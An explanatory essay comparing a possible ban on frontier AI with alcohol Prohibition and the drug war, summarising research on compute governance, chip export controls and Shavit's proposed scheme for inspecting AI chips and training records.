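# Why compute governance researchers think AI chips are easier to control than alcohol or drugs

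## The argument from Prohibition and the reply from compute governance

Compute governance means using control over computing hardware, or knowledge of who holds it, to make and enforce rules about artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute governance might help enforce a ban on frontier AI, meaning a law or treaty that forbids anyone to train models more capable than some agreed limit. Some people think such a ban would fail, as did Prohibition (the United States' attempt to outlaw alcohol between 1920 and 1933) and the later war on drugs. Compute governance researchers give reasons to doubt this. One is that the largest models depend on a small class of expensive chips made by a few firms.

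### Why a ban might fail

Sceptics argue that banning the sale of something does not stop people wanting it. When supply shrinks and demand does not, the price rises, and anyone still willing to sell earns more per bottle or per gram than a legal trader could. Breaking the ban therefore becomes profitable, and tighter enforcement raises the profits of those who get through. Economists expect much the same of any trade barrier that creates a wide price gap between its two sides. Sellers also go into hiding, move to places with weaker police and favour goods that pack more value into less space. The state has to follow them with more officers, courts and prisons, until voters tire of the cost.

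All of this could happen with AI. Companies and governments badly want advanced models for profit and military strength, and a developer who secretly trained a forbidden model would face little competition. AI may be harder to control than alcohol in one respect, because a ban on frontier AI might have to stop nearly every violation. A single forbidden model could do the damage that the ban's supporters fear, whereas the harm from alcohol grows roughly with how much people drink, so a ban that halves drinking still prevents much of the harm.

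### What the bans did to drinking and drug use

Estimates of drinking under Prohibition are indirect because nobody kept sales figures for the illegal trade. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), the economists Miron and Zwiebel estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that it fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose over the next several years to between 60 and 70 percent. Consumption was about the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, and it took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

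Other estimates are less favorable to the ban. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, accounted for other influences on drinking and concluded that Prohibition had only a modest effect, and may even have raised consumption. Dills and Miron estimated that it reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease caused by heavy drinking, by about 10 to 20 percent. Cirrhosis takes years to develop, so it is an imprecise measure of how much people drank in any given year. By contrast, *Did Prohibition Really Work?* treats the ban as a public health measure and credits it with holding down drinking per person long after repeal. The premise that Prohibition failed is therefore debatable. It may well have reduced drinking, but it plainly did not end it, and ending the activity is probably the standard that matters for frontier AI.

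The evidence on the illegal market fits the sceptics' account better. According to *From Prohibition to Regulation*, an article in the *Milbank Quarterly*, Americans broke the law openly and could easily find alcohol in most of the country. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* reports that Americans spent more on alcohol each year during Prohibition than before it, although they seem to have drunk less. Higher prices caused by scarcity would explain both changes.

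Drug bans have lasted far longer, and the market has kept growing. UN News (2026) reports that 331 million people used illegal drugs in 2024, or 6.2 percent of the world's population aged 15 to 64, up from 5.2 percent a decade earlier. IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), a commentary from a group that campaigns for drug-policy reform, instead cites the 34 percent rise in the number of users, a good part of which comes from population growth. Supply has grown faster. A UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) release on ReliefWeb puts world cocaine production in 2023 at 3,708 tons, nearly 34 percent more than the year before.

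Traffickers have also adapted much as the sceptics would predict. UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026) describes how traffickers supplying Europe moved away from large shipments and towards smaller ports in 2024. Chemists also keep inventing substances. UNODC (2026) counted 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024, 118 of which had never appeared before. Policing drugs takes a great deal of effort, and in the same year about 5.9 million people came into formal contact with the criminal justice system over drug offences, roughly two thirds of them for use or possession.

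The growth in these figures does not prove that bans have no effect, because nobody can observe how much cocaine, for example, people would take if shops sold it. Dawan Africa's *UNODC warns global drug trade is rapidly evolving* reports that Afghanistan's 2022 ban on drug production significantly reduced the world's supply of opium and heroin. The conditions were unusual for a drug, since most of the world's opium came from Afghanistan at the time and poppies grow in open fields where officials can see them. The same article describes traffickers turning to synthetic drugs, which need no fields, to get round the law.

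### What made alcohol and drugs hard to suppress

The Afghan case suggests that the outcome of a ban depends a good deal on how people make the banned product. Alcohol is close to the worst case because a household can make it from sugar or grain, water and yeast, which no government can keep from its citizens. Many synthetic drugs require more skill and some controlled chemicals, but a small laboratory is enough to make them, and if the state bans one compound, a chemist can often switch to a similar one.

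Alcohol and drugs are also easy to hide in useful quantities. A drinker can carry an evening's supply in a hip flask. A dose of a strong synthetic opioid weighs far less than a grain of rice, so an envelope can hold thousands of doses. Customs officers who search one container in fifty will miss most of the contraband.

Bans on alcohol and drugs are also hard to enforce because hundreds of millions of users buy from a vast number of small sellers, and when the police arrest one seller, another takes their place. Neither the buyer nor the seller has any reason to report a sale. AI would present the same problem, since a company that trained a forbidden model in secret would also have no customer with a reason to report it. The other difficulties depend on cheap ingredients, small workshops and goods that fit in a pocket, and the makers and users of the largest AI models seem to differ in these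 respects.

### The two papers behind the reply

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of that difference. Its nineteen authors came from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, where five of them worked. They argue that compute is the easiest of AI's main ingredients to govern, because outsiders can detect it, owners can withhold it, regulators can count it and few firms supply it. Governments could use it to see who is building what, to steer resources towards some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules.

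Sastry and colleagues do not prescribe a ban or any other specific policy. They state on the first page that being an author does not imply agreement with every claim, and they differ widely over which of the measures they describe would be desirable, if any. They include slowing or pausing AI as one of many possible uses of compute, and sketch two ways to do it. A government could cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, or buy most of the new chips and release them gradually, as some states do with oil reserves.

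The researchers acknowledge that a cap would probably raise the price of compute, discourage investment in chip factories and turn powerful firms against the policy. A reserve would cost a great deal up front and could give its managers excessive power. Sastry and colleagues leave open whether anyone should have such control over the pace of a whole technical field. The argument from Prohibition also starts with a higher price, but their case that chips are governable does not depend on denying that a cap would raise prices.

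The other paper, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), is narrower and more technical. Shavit, then at Harvard University, asks how one party could check that another had kept to agreed rules when training large models. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022, and he uses it as an example of the training that inspectors would need to catch. His proposal combines records kept on the chips, inspections and a register of who owns each chip. He calls it a high-level design, and it has unsolved problems, including how to reliably tell a true record of how a developer trained a model from a forged one. Nobody had a provably secure method for this when he wrote. He expects that the design would have to change, or guarantee less, if such problems proved unsolvable.

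The checks Shavit proposes could support a ban, but they could also support a duty to report large projects, a requirement to seek approval first, or an obligation to add safety measures to a finished model. He wants, in part, to make blunter bans unnecessary. He worries that governments which cannot tell harmful training from useful training will restrict both, and he cites the October 2022 American controls on chip sales to China as an early sign. He suggests that if the two governments had a trustworthy way to check how buyers used their chips, they might agree on permitted uses and lift some of the restrictions.

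Neither paper discusses Prohibition or the war on drugs, so the contrast between chips and alcohol or drugs is an extension of their argument. It combines their facts about chips with facts about alcohol and drugs from other sources. The papers themselves compare chips with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of AI, and with uranium, which governments have tracked for decades to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither uses the word "alcohol" in its text. Sastry and colleagues mention drugs twice, both times to point out that authorities can close an illegal online drug market by shutting down its servers, and they use "prohibitions" only in the general sense of things that a rule forbids. Shavit mentions drugs only in the title of a cited work on drug discovery.

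### Chips, training runs and weights

An AI chip here means a high-end processor designed for AI work in data centres. The usual example is the H100, from the American firm Nvidia. The term excludes the chips in phones, laptops and gaming computers, even though some of them can run AI programs.

Developers train a model by running many such chips on a body of data, often for weeks or months. The size of this training run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that the chips carry out, each called a FLOP, short for "floating-point operation". GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Shavit calculates that ten H100s could do that in a year. A run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some four hundred times larger, would take about 4,000 of them a year. He assumes that every chip works at full speed without a pause. Sastry and colleagues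 assume 30 percent of full speed in a cost estimate, which would more than triple the number of chips needed.

Counting the operations used in training lets lawmakers define what they are regulating. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A ban could use the same kind of threshold, although the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

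A training run produces a set of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model responds to what users type. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file, so a leaked model is easier to pass around than any drug. Running one copy takes far less computing power than training the model, and Shavit accepts that people could spread a forbidden model undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. Control over chips therefore has to take effect before the training run ends.

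Before that point, a ban that worked through AI chips would have a narrow target. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. (They also give the second share as 0.00026 percent, or about one in 385,000.) Sales of AI chips have grown hugely since then, so today's share is probably higher. The estimate also counts a washing machine's controller the same as an H100, and the AI chips' share of computing power would be much larger. But the number of devices is more useful for the comparison with Prohibition, because it affects how many owners the authorities would have to deal with. Prohibition outlawed making, selling and transporting alcohol, which people in almost any household could do, while a rule confined to AI chips would exempt nearly all computers.

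## Four properties of AI chips and the firms that make them

A narrow target helps a government only if it can find the chips, keep them from people who break the rules and count them. Sastry and colleagues call the properties that make this possible detectability, excludability and quantifiability, and they add a fourth, the concentration of the supply chain in a few firms. They compare compute with the other ingredients of AI, and with the trained model, on each property.

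| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are matters of judgement. A trained model rates high on concentration because only some tens of organisations work at the frontier. It rates low on detectability. One copy can run on perhaps a few dozen chips in a room that nobody would notice. Under each property below, this report adds comparisons with alcohol and drugs that are not part of the paper's argument.

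### Detectability

A large cluster of AI chips uses as much electricity as a town. Sastry and colleagues cite a machine with 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business had announced. Nvidia sells H100s in units of eight that draw 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 units in this machine need about 25.5 megawatts, before any power for networking, storage or cooling. The building for such a machine can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. Its owner also needs permits and an allocation of power.

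Outsiders can find many of these sites. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that the research group Epoch AI built from satellite images, permits and other open records. At launch, it covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. (An H100-equivalent is the amount of computing power in one H100 chip, used to count different chips in a single unit.) Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

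To find large AI data centers in satellite images, analysts look for cooling equipment, a substation and rows of backup generators, according to Epoch AI. Chinese operators often put a building over the substation, but the cables are still visible. Heat and power lines also help identify a site. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, points out that the transmission lines for such a load are easy to see from space.

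The owners of these sites had little reason to hide them, which makes this weaker evidence about a ban. Someone training a forbidden model could build underground or inside another industrial plant. Sastry and colleagues accept this, but they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground and expect hiding one would add a good deal to the cost.

Finding a data centre also does not show what runs in it. Most large data centres hold ordinary servers, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish the ones built for AI. Infrared images can suggest that a data centre is in use, because chips that run constantly may keep it within a narrow temperature range all day. To learn which models the chips are training, a regulator would need to visit the data centre or get reports from its owner, which raise privacy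 concerns.

Small sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, estimates that 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about 1 megawatt. Large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses can have similar power use, and somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres are at least that big. An operator could also generate its own electricity and stay out of the utility's records. Chips in transit are even harder to spot because, unlike uranium, they emit no radiation that port equipment could detect.

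A big cluster is nonetheless far easier to find than a still, which fits in a cellar and runs on a kitchen stove. Indoor cannabis farms are more like clusters in this respect, since heat from the lamps and large electricity bills have exposed some growers. A box of loose chips, however, is about as easy to hide as a case of whisky.

### Excludability

A chip's owner can control who uses it, usually through software but also by unplugging it. Hackers sometimes steal computing time, but the owner can expel them after noticing the intrusion. Compute is also a rival good, meaning that two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time.

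Published data and algorithms have neither feature. Anyone who has downloaded a paper can pass it on at almost no cost, even if the publisher deletes the original. Sastry and colleagues cite RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Most AI developers train on chips that they rent over the internet from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Renting makes it easier to exclude a developer if the regulator has authority over the cloud company, because the company can cut off a customer at any time. But it weakens a rule that covers only the shipment of chips, because a company barred from importing them can rent the same chips in another country.

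American rules on sales to China show both sides of this. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences for these chips, but it now decides case by case, provided the seller meets certain conditions (Federal Register, 2026). Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and the sales must not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export. The buyer must screen its customers to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely, and the seller must list remote users with ties to China or any of seven other places.

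These conditions apply to chips sent to China. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters that they also needed a licence for chips meant for companies with a Chinese parent. But a company that rents access to chips never takes delivery of them. In November BIS (2026) announced a further rule to stop such companies from avoiding the controls by using data centres in third countries.

That rule took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises it. Anyone who exports or transfers AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers later transfers and changes of use.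 Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it sees a risk that buyers will pass them on, but exempted qualifying American companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. A cluster of 760 H100s draws about 1 megawatt and would be hard to identify from outside, so the rule depends on what sellers and cloud companies know about their customers. A customer that hid its Chinese parent behind a front company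 might well go undetected.

AI chips and alcohol are both rival goods, meaning that two people can't use the same unit at once. But access to chips is easier to control after the sale, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run, whereas a bootlegger's customer takes the bottle away.

### Quantifiability

Inspectors can count chips, and each type of chip has a known speed. With those two figures, anyone can estimate how large a training run a cluster could carry out:

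FLOP = number of chips × operations per second × share of full speed × seconds

Suppose that a developer runs 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most 990 trillion operations per second, and it reaches 30 percent of that on average, the share that Sastry and colleagues assume:

20,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is a little over twice the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the paper gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The same cluster would need about 195 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the revoked American order. A site with 1,000 H100s, small enough to pass for a hospital, could match GPT-4's training run in a little over two years, but it would take almost eleven years to reach the threshold unless its operator could link it with many others.

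The estimate is approximate. A team that reached 40 percent of full speed instead of 30 would get a third more computation out of the same chips. Chips also work faster on less precise numbers, which developers increasingly use in training, so a simple count of operations can combine operations of different precision. Even so, compute is much easier to measure than talent. Citation counts, for example, vary by field and favour older researchers. Analysts can even make rough estimates of compute for whole countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are.

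The size of a training run is a much poorer measure of danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than 1/200 of GPT-4's total. The American order accordingly set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Cheap changes after training can matter too. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed a Meta model's safety features with $200 and a single graphics processor. Algorithms also improve each year, so developers can train increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed threshold.

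Alcohol may be easier to quantify than chips. Tax officials have long measured the volume and strength of spirits, and litres of pure alcohol are a better guide to harm than FLOP. But under Prohibition, nobody could count the illegal supply. Unrecorded chips would cause the same problem, and how many there could be depends partly on who can make them.

### Concentration

When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip. Nvidia designs its chips and contracts other companies to manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung of South Korea had the rest.

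TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength, to print the finest circuits on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, has made them, and developing the technology took decades and billions of dollars. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States have made nearly all of it.

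AI chip production is more concentrated than the trade in nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting countries, controls a list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, and each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Concentrated production can also help enforce a drug ban, as it did with Afghan opium. Under Prohibition, home brewers could replace a closed brewery. Replacing TSMC or ASML would be far harder, though a large country might eventually do it.

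Sastry and colleagues warn that refusing to sell chips to a country gives it more reason to build its own supply chain. They expect building one to be "incredibly challenging" for China, but a country that succeeds would be much harder for outsiders to govern through compute. They also report the view that China was seeking independence long before the controls of October 2022, in which case the controls would have sped up the effort but not caused it.

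Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that China was pursuing every layer of AI, from chips to applications. By June, Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers while Nvidia retreated, according to Deng (2026) in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. Huawei has since brought its next AI chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to Ma (2026) in *China's chip push gains momentum*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. In the same paper, Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, credited tighter American controls and rising demand for the drive towards self-sufficiency. A state-run paper has an interest in presenting the controls as self-defeating, but its account fits the warning.

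China's output of AI chips is still tiny beside Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives it roughly 200 times as much computing power overall. By 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times as Chinese production grows, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte to widen to nine times, leaving an overall lead of about 100 times. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, similarly finds that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. It also calculates that three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. On those figures,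 China's computing power depends more in the short run on what the United States decides to sell it than on the progress of Chinese factories.

Memory is the tightest limit for now. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei sells chips with its own version of this memory but does not name the manufacturer. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, took in about $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly seven times as much as a year earlier, but it credits this to extra capacity and high prices for memory in general.

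Chinese factories are also behind in printing circuits. Epoch AI describes Huawei as stuck on 5 to 7 nanometre-class processes (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips), as one would expect without access to ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Some experts think older machines can also make high-end chips, though much less efficiently. Huawei plans to get round the limit by stacking circuits, but its first AI chip of this kind is not due until 2030.

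Chinese developers have had their own reasons to prefer foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will train on Western chips when they can get them. Otherwise, they can still use Chinese chips at a higher cost. Huawei has already built a large data centre with its own chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

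A complete Chinese supply chain would probably also run through a few large companies and factories, so the Chinese government could control it in much the same way. The United States and its allies can restrict the supply of the best chips today without China's consent, but a decades-long ban on frontier AI would probably require that consent.

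## Shavit's inspection scheme and the fear of drug-war policing

If China and the United States agreed to ban frontier AI, each would want proof that the other was complying. Shavit designed his scheme to supply that proof. He calls the party that trains models the Prover and the party that checks on it the Verifier. The Prover might be a company that answers to its own government, or a country that answers to an international body. Shavit assumes that the Prover may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant, and that it may be able to use a state's hackers.

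### Snapshots, training records and a chip directory

During training, developers split a large model's weights across many chips, because no single chip's memory can hold them all. In Shavit's design, each chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) interrupts the work at random moments and copies the chip's share of the weights to storage. The Prover keeps the copy and gives the Verifier only a hash, a short code computed from the copy that practically no other data would produce. The Verifier can later demand the copy and check that it matches the hash. A chip's share of the weights can identify the training run because it contains millions of values or more, which depend on that run's data, settings and random starting point.

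The Prover also keeps a record of each training run, including the data in order, the settings and full copies of the weights at intervals. For every snapshot that inspectors find, the Prover must produce the matching record. Repeating the full training run would take as much compute as the original, so the Verifier retrains the model over a few short stretches and checks that the results are close to the saved weights. To protect trade secrets, the retraining and checking would happen on a cluster that both sides trust, cut off from outside networks. The Verifier would learn whether the record was genuine and whether the run followed the rules, without seeing the data or the model.

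None of this works on chips the Verifier doesn't know about. Shavit therefore wants an international directory of AI chips and their owners. Monitors would count the chips at the factories (fewer than two dozen could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023) and follow them through packaging to the buyer. If any disappeared on the way, the last holder would be held responsible.

Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory and either visit them or have the owner send them to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. Shavit thinks remote reports would deter most owners, but someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features. Doing that without leaving visible damage is much harder.

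### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip from each forbidden run. Shavit calculates how many they must sample in each inspection period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · Tm/T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to sample in each inspection period | To be found |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
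| H | Size of the training run, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| C | Chips that the Prover owns | 100,000 |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
| Tm | Length of the inspection period, in days | 30 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

The value of a is roughly that of an H100 at full speed. At that speed the run takes H/a, or about 114,600, chip-days, so finishing it in 30 days requires at least 3,819 chips. That is 3.8 percent of the Prover's stock. A chip that logs a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95 percent chance of logging at least one in 30 days. A chip picked at random therefore has a probability of about 0.0363 of holding a snapshot from the run. The probability that all s samples miss is (1 − 0.0363)^s, which the inspectors want to bring down to 0.1:

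s ≥ log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.0363) ≈ 62

That makes about 62 chips a month, or 758 a year. Shavit's table lists 771 a year, the formula's result when the same run lasts a year. The run then uses only 314 chips, but inspectors get about twelve chances to find one of them, so the Prover gains almost nothing by stretching out the run.

The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice H. A snapshot from before the run reached H doesn't prove that it went on to reach H, because the Prover could have stopped there. With the values above, inspectors could expect to catch nine out of ten runs of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of GPT-4's training run. They would need to sample about twice as many chips to catch the same share of runs half that size.

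Policing smaller training runs requires inspecting many more chips. The same Prover would have to submit 60 chips a year if the threshold were 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but about 24,300, nearly a quarter of its stock, if the threshold were the size of GPT-3's run.

Shavit also estimates how many inspectors it would take to catch training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. He assumes a stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would then need to sample about 232,000 chips a year, which would take 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

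This estimate assumes a stock equal to 30 million H100s, only about twice the number of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated worldwide in January 2026. The actual stock may soon exceed that, and the number of inspectors would then have to grow in proportion. But a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cut the number of inspectors to about 23. Both figures include only the people who check chips. Others would have to watch the factories, maintain the directory and test the training records.

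### What remains unsolved

The hardest problem is telling a true training record from a forged one. Shavit builds on proof of learning, a method that lets developers show that they trained a particular model, but other researchers have since found ways to fool it. His task is harder, because a Prover hiding a forbidden run might spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training. But the Verifier can keep its tests secret until the Prover has committed to a record, much as the IAEA keeps some of its methods secret. It can also make the Prover register its data and settings before training starts, though this is difficult with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, so much of the data does not exist in advance.

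Chips already in use are another gap. When Shavit wrote, makers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many lacked the security features his scheme needs, and governments might be unable to add the features or even find the chips. Makers have delivered millions more since. Unless those have the right features, each year of delay leaves more chips that inspectors cannot check properly.

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing an unrelated calculation, so he would exempt some chips from logging. The Verifier could then vouch only for the chips the Prover allowed it to monitor, which is a much weaker assurance than a ban would need. Shavit hopes Verifiers could press owners to include more chips over time.

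*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes network taps, which could help with some of these problems. These devices record random samples of the data going into and out of AI chips, so that inspectors can rerun small pieces of a computation and compare the results with the recordings. This method resembles Shavit's check on training records, but it works on much smaller pieces and also limits what else the chips could have been sending one another. Fitting taps to the connections of individual chips would be very difficult, and taps between servers reveal less.

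*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* presents limits on communication between chips as more promising in the near term. Each chip could exchange data quickly with a small group of perhaps 128 chips, but only slowly with all others. Large training runs need fast links among thousands of chips, so inspectors could rule out such runs without reading anyone's code. The survey describes this approach as feasible with existing technology and possibly one of the best options if governments need verification soon, though it has downsides. It rates attempts to recognise training from power use and similar signals as much less promising. Communication limits do not authenticate a training record, but a ban on all very large runs may not require that authentication.

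### The comparison with uranium

Shavit takes nuclear inspection as his precedent. Centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs if operators arrange them differently and run them longer. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the IAEA checks that countries use nuclear technology only as they have promised. Shavit credits this system with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while 33 have nuclear power.

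Sastry and colleagues draw the same analogy at more length. Enriching uranium and making AI chips are both slow, expensive processes that outsiders can monitor, and regulators could track chips with serial numbers and tamper-proof seals, as they do nuclear material. A chip is more like a centrifuge than uranium, though, because it does the processing.

They also point out where the nuclear analogy fails. States that knew how to design a bomb have often been unable to build one, but a moderately skilled person with leaked model weights can skip the training. The nuclear system also took decades and several crises to develop, and it did not stop North Korea from building up its nuclear capacity, partly through illegal networks. Even one such failure might be enough to defeat a ban on frontier AI.

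Uranium also has far fewer uses than AI chips, as a writer who goes by dsj objects in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 September 2025. Large quantities of uranium are useful mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can make sure that it goes only to power stations without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so dsj expects tight control to intrude on everyone who relies on them. No known mechanism singles out the excessively risky uses while protecting the privacy of nearly all the others. The writer, who reports having played a leading role in advising the American government on chip export controls, spent months looking for such a mechanism and concluded that there probably isn't one.

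Shavit's paper partly supports the fear of drug-war policing, because he has no proven way to check the records that would distinguish useful training from harmful training. His scheme would also affect small projects. Inspectors cannot tell from one snapshot whether it came from a large or small run, so the Prover must keep records of every run on the chips they might sample. This would include a university group's work on a few monitored chips rented from a cloud company.

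The objection has less force against a ban on all very large runs, whatever their purpose. To enforce such a ban, inspectors mainly need to know how many chips are working together, and limits on communication between chips could establish this without exposing anyone's data. But such limits would also prevent harmless projects that need that many connected chips.

### Would enforcement resemble the drug war?

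The blogger Scott Alexander compares chips with drugs in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). He is defending Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and the chips would eventually carry software that let either country halt them. Critics had called the plan an Orwellian dystopia.

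Alexander separates the direct effect of a rule from the effects of enforcing it. A ban on cocaine stops people who enjoy it from getting it, but enforcing the ban also led to no-knock raids, street searches, sniffer dogs at airports and the rise of drug cartels. By contrast, people outside the trade hardly notice the American rules on Xanax, an anti-anxiety medicine that can be addictive. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. A month's supply costs about $14, although doctors face a lot of paperwork and patients sometimes face severe shortages.

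Alexander expects chip rules to resemble those for Xanax but to be easier to enforce, because fewer and bigger companies make chips. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th.

The comparison with Xanax fits controls on chips better than it fits a ban on training certain models, because patients can get Xanax legally with a prescription, while a company that wanted to train a forbidden model would have no lawful way to do it. Registration can also fail. Opioid painkillers passed through the same American system of registered factories and pharmacies, and vast quantities still reached people who misused them, a case Alexander does not discuss. Chips are easier to check than pills because they aren't consumed when used, so inspectors can return next month and count the same ones again.

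Enforcement for registered chips would probably look more like a factory inspection than a drug raid. A few hundred inspectors would examine chips whose owners had agreed to the checks, whereas drug offences bring millions of people into contact with the criminal justice system each year. Shavit stresses that his scheme needs the Prover's continuing consent, which Prohibition agents did not have from bootleggers. He notes that Russia let American inspectors make random checks on its missiles under the START treaties because it gained the same assurance about American missiles. Finding smuggled, unregistered chips would still take customs searches and ordinary police work.

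### Concentrated power

A system that left most people alone could still give its managers too much power. The writer dsj argues that whoever ran chip controls worldwide would control an enormously important resource, and might use it to make their own rule permanent at a time when democracy is weakening. dsj thinks this danger is probably greater than the one the controls would prevent, but still accepts some export controls and rules that make sellers identify their customers.

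Sastry and colleagues share part of this concern. Hackers might take over a switch that lets regulators disable chips remotely, and powerful companies might influence the regulator to serve their own interests. As a safeguard, they discuss requiring several parties to approve each risky training run, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. This would prevent any government from acting alone, but it would also give every party a veto over technical progress.

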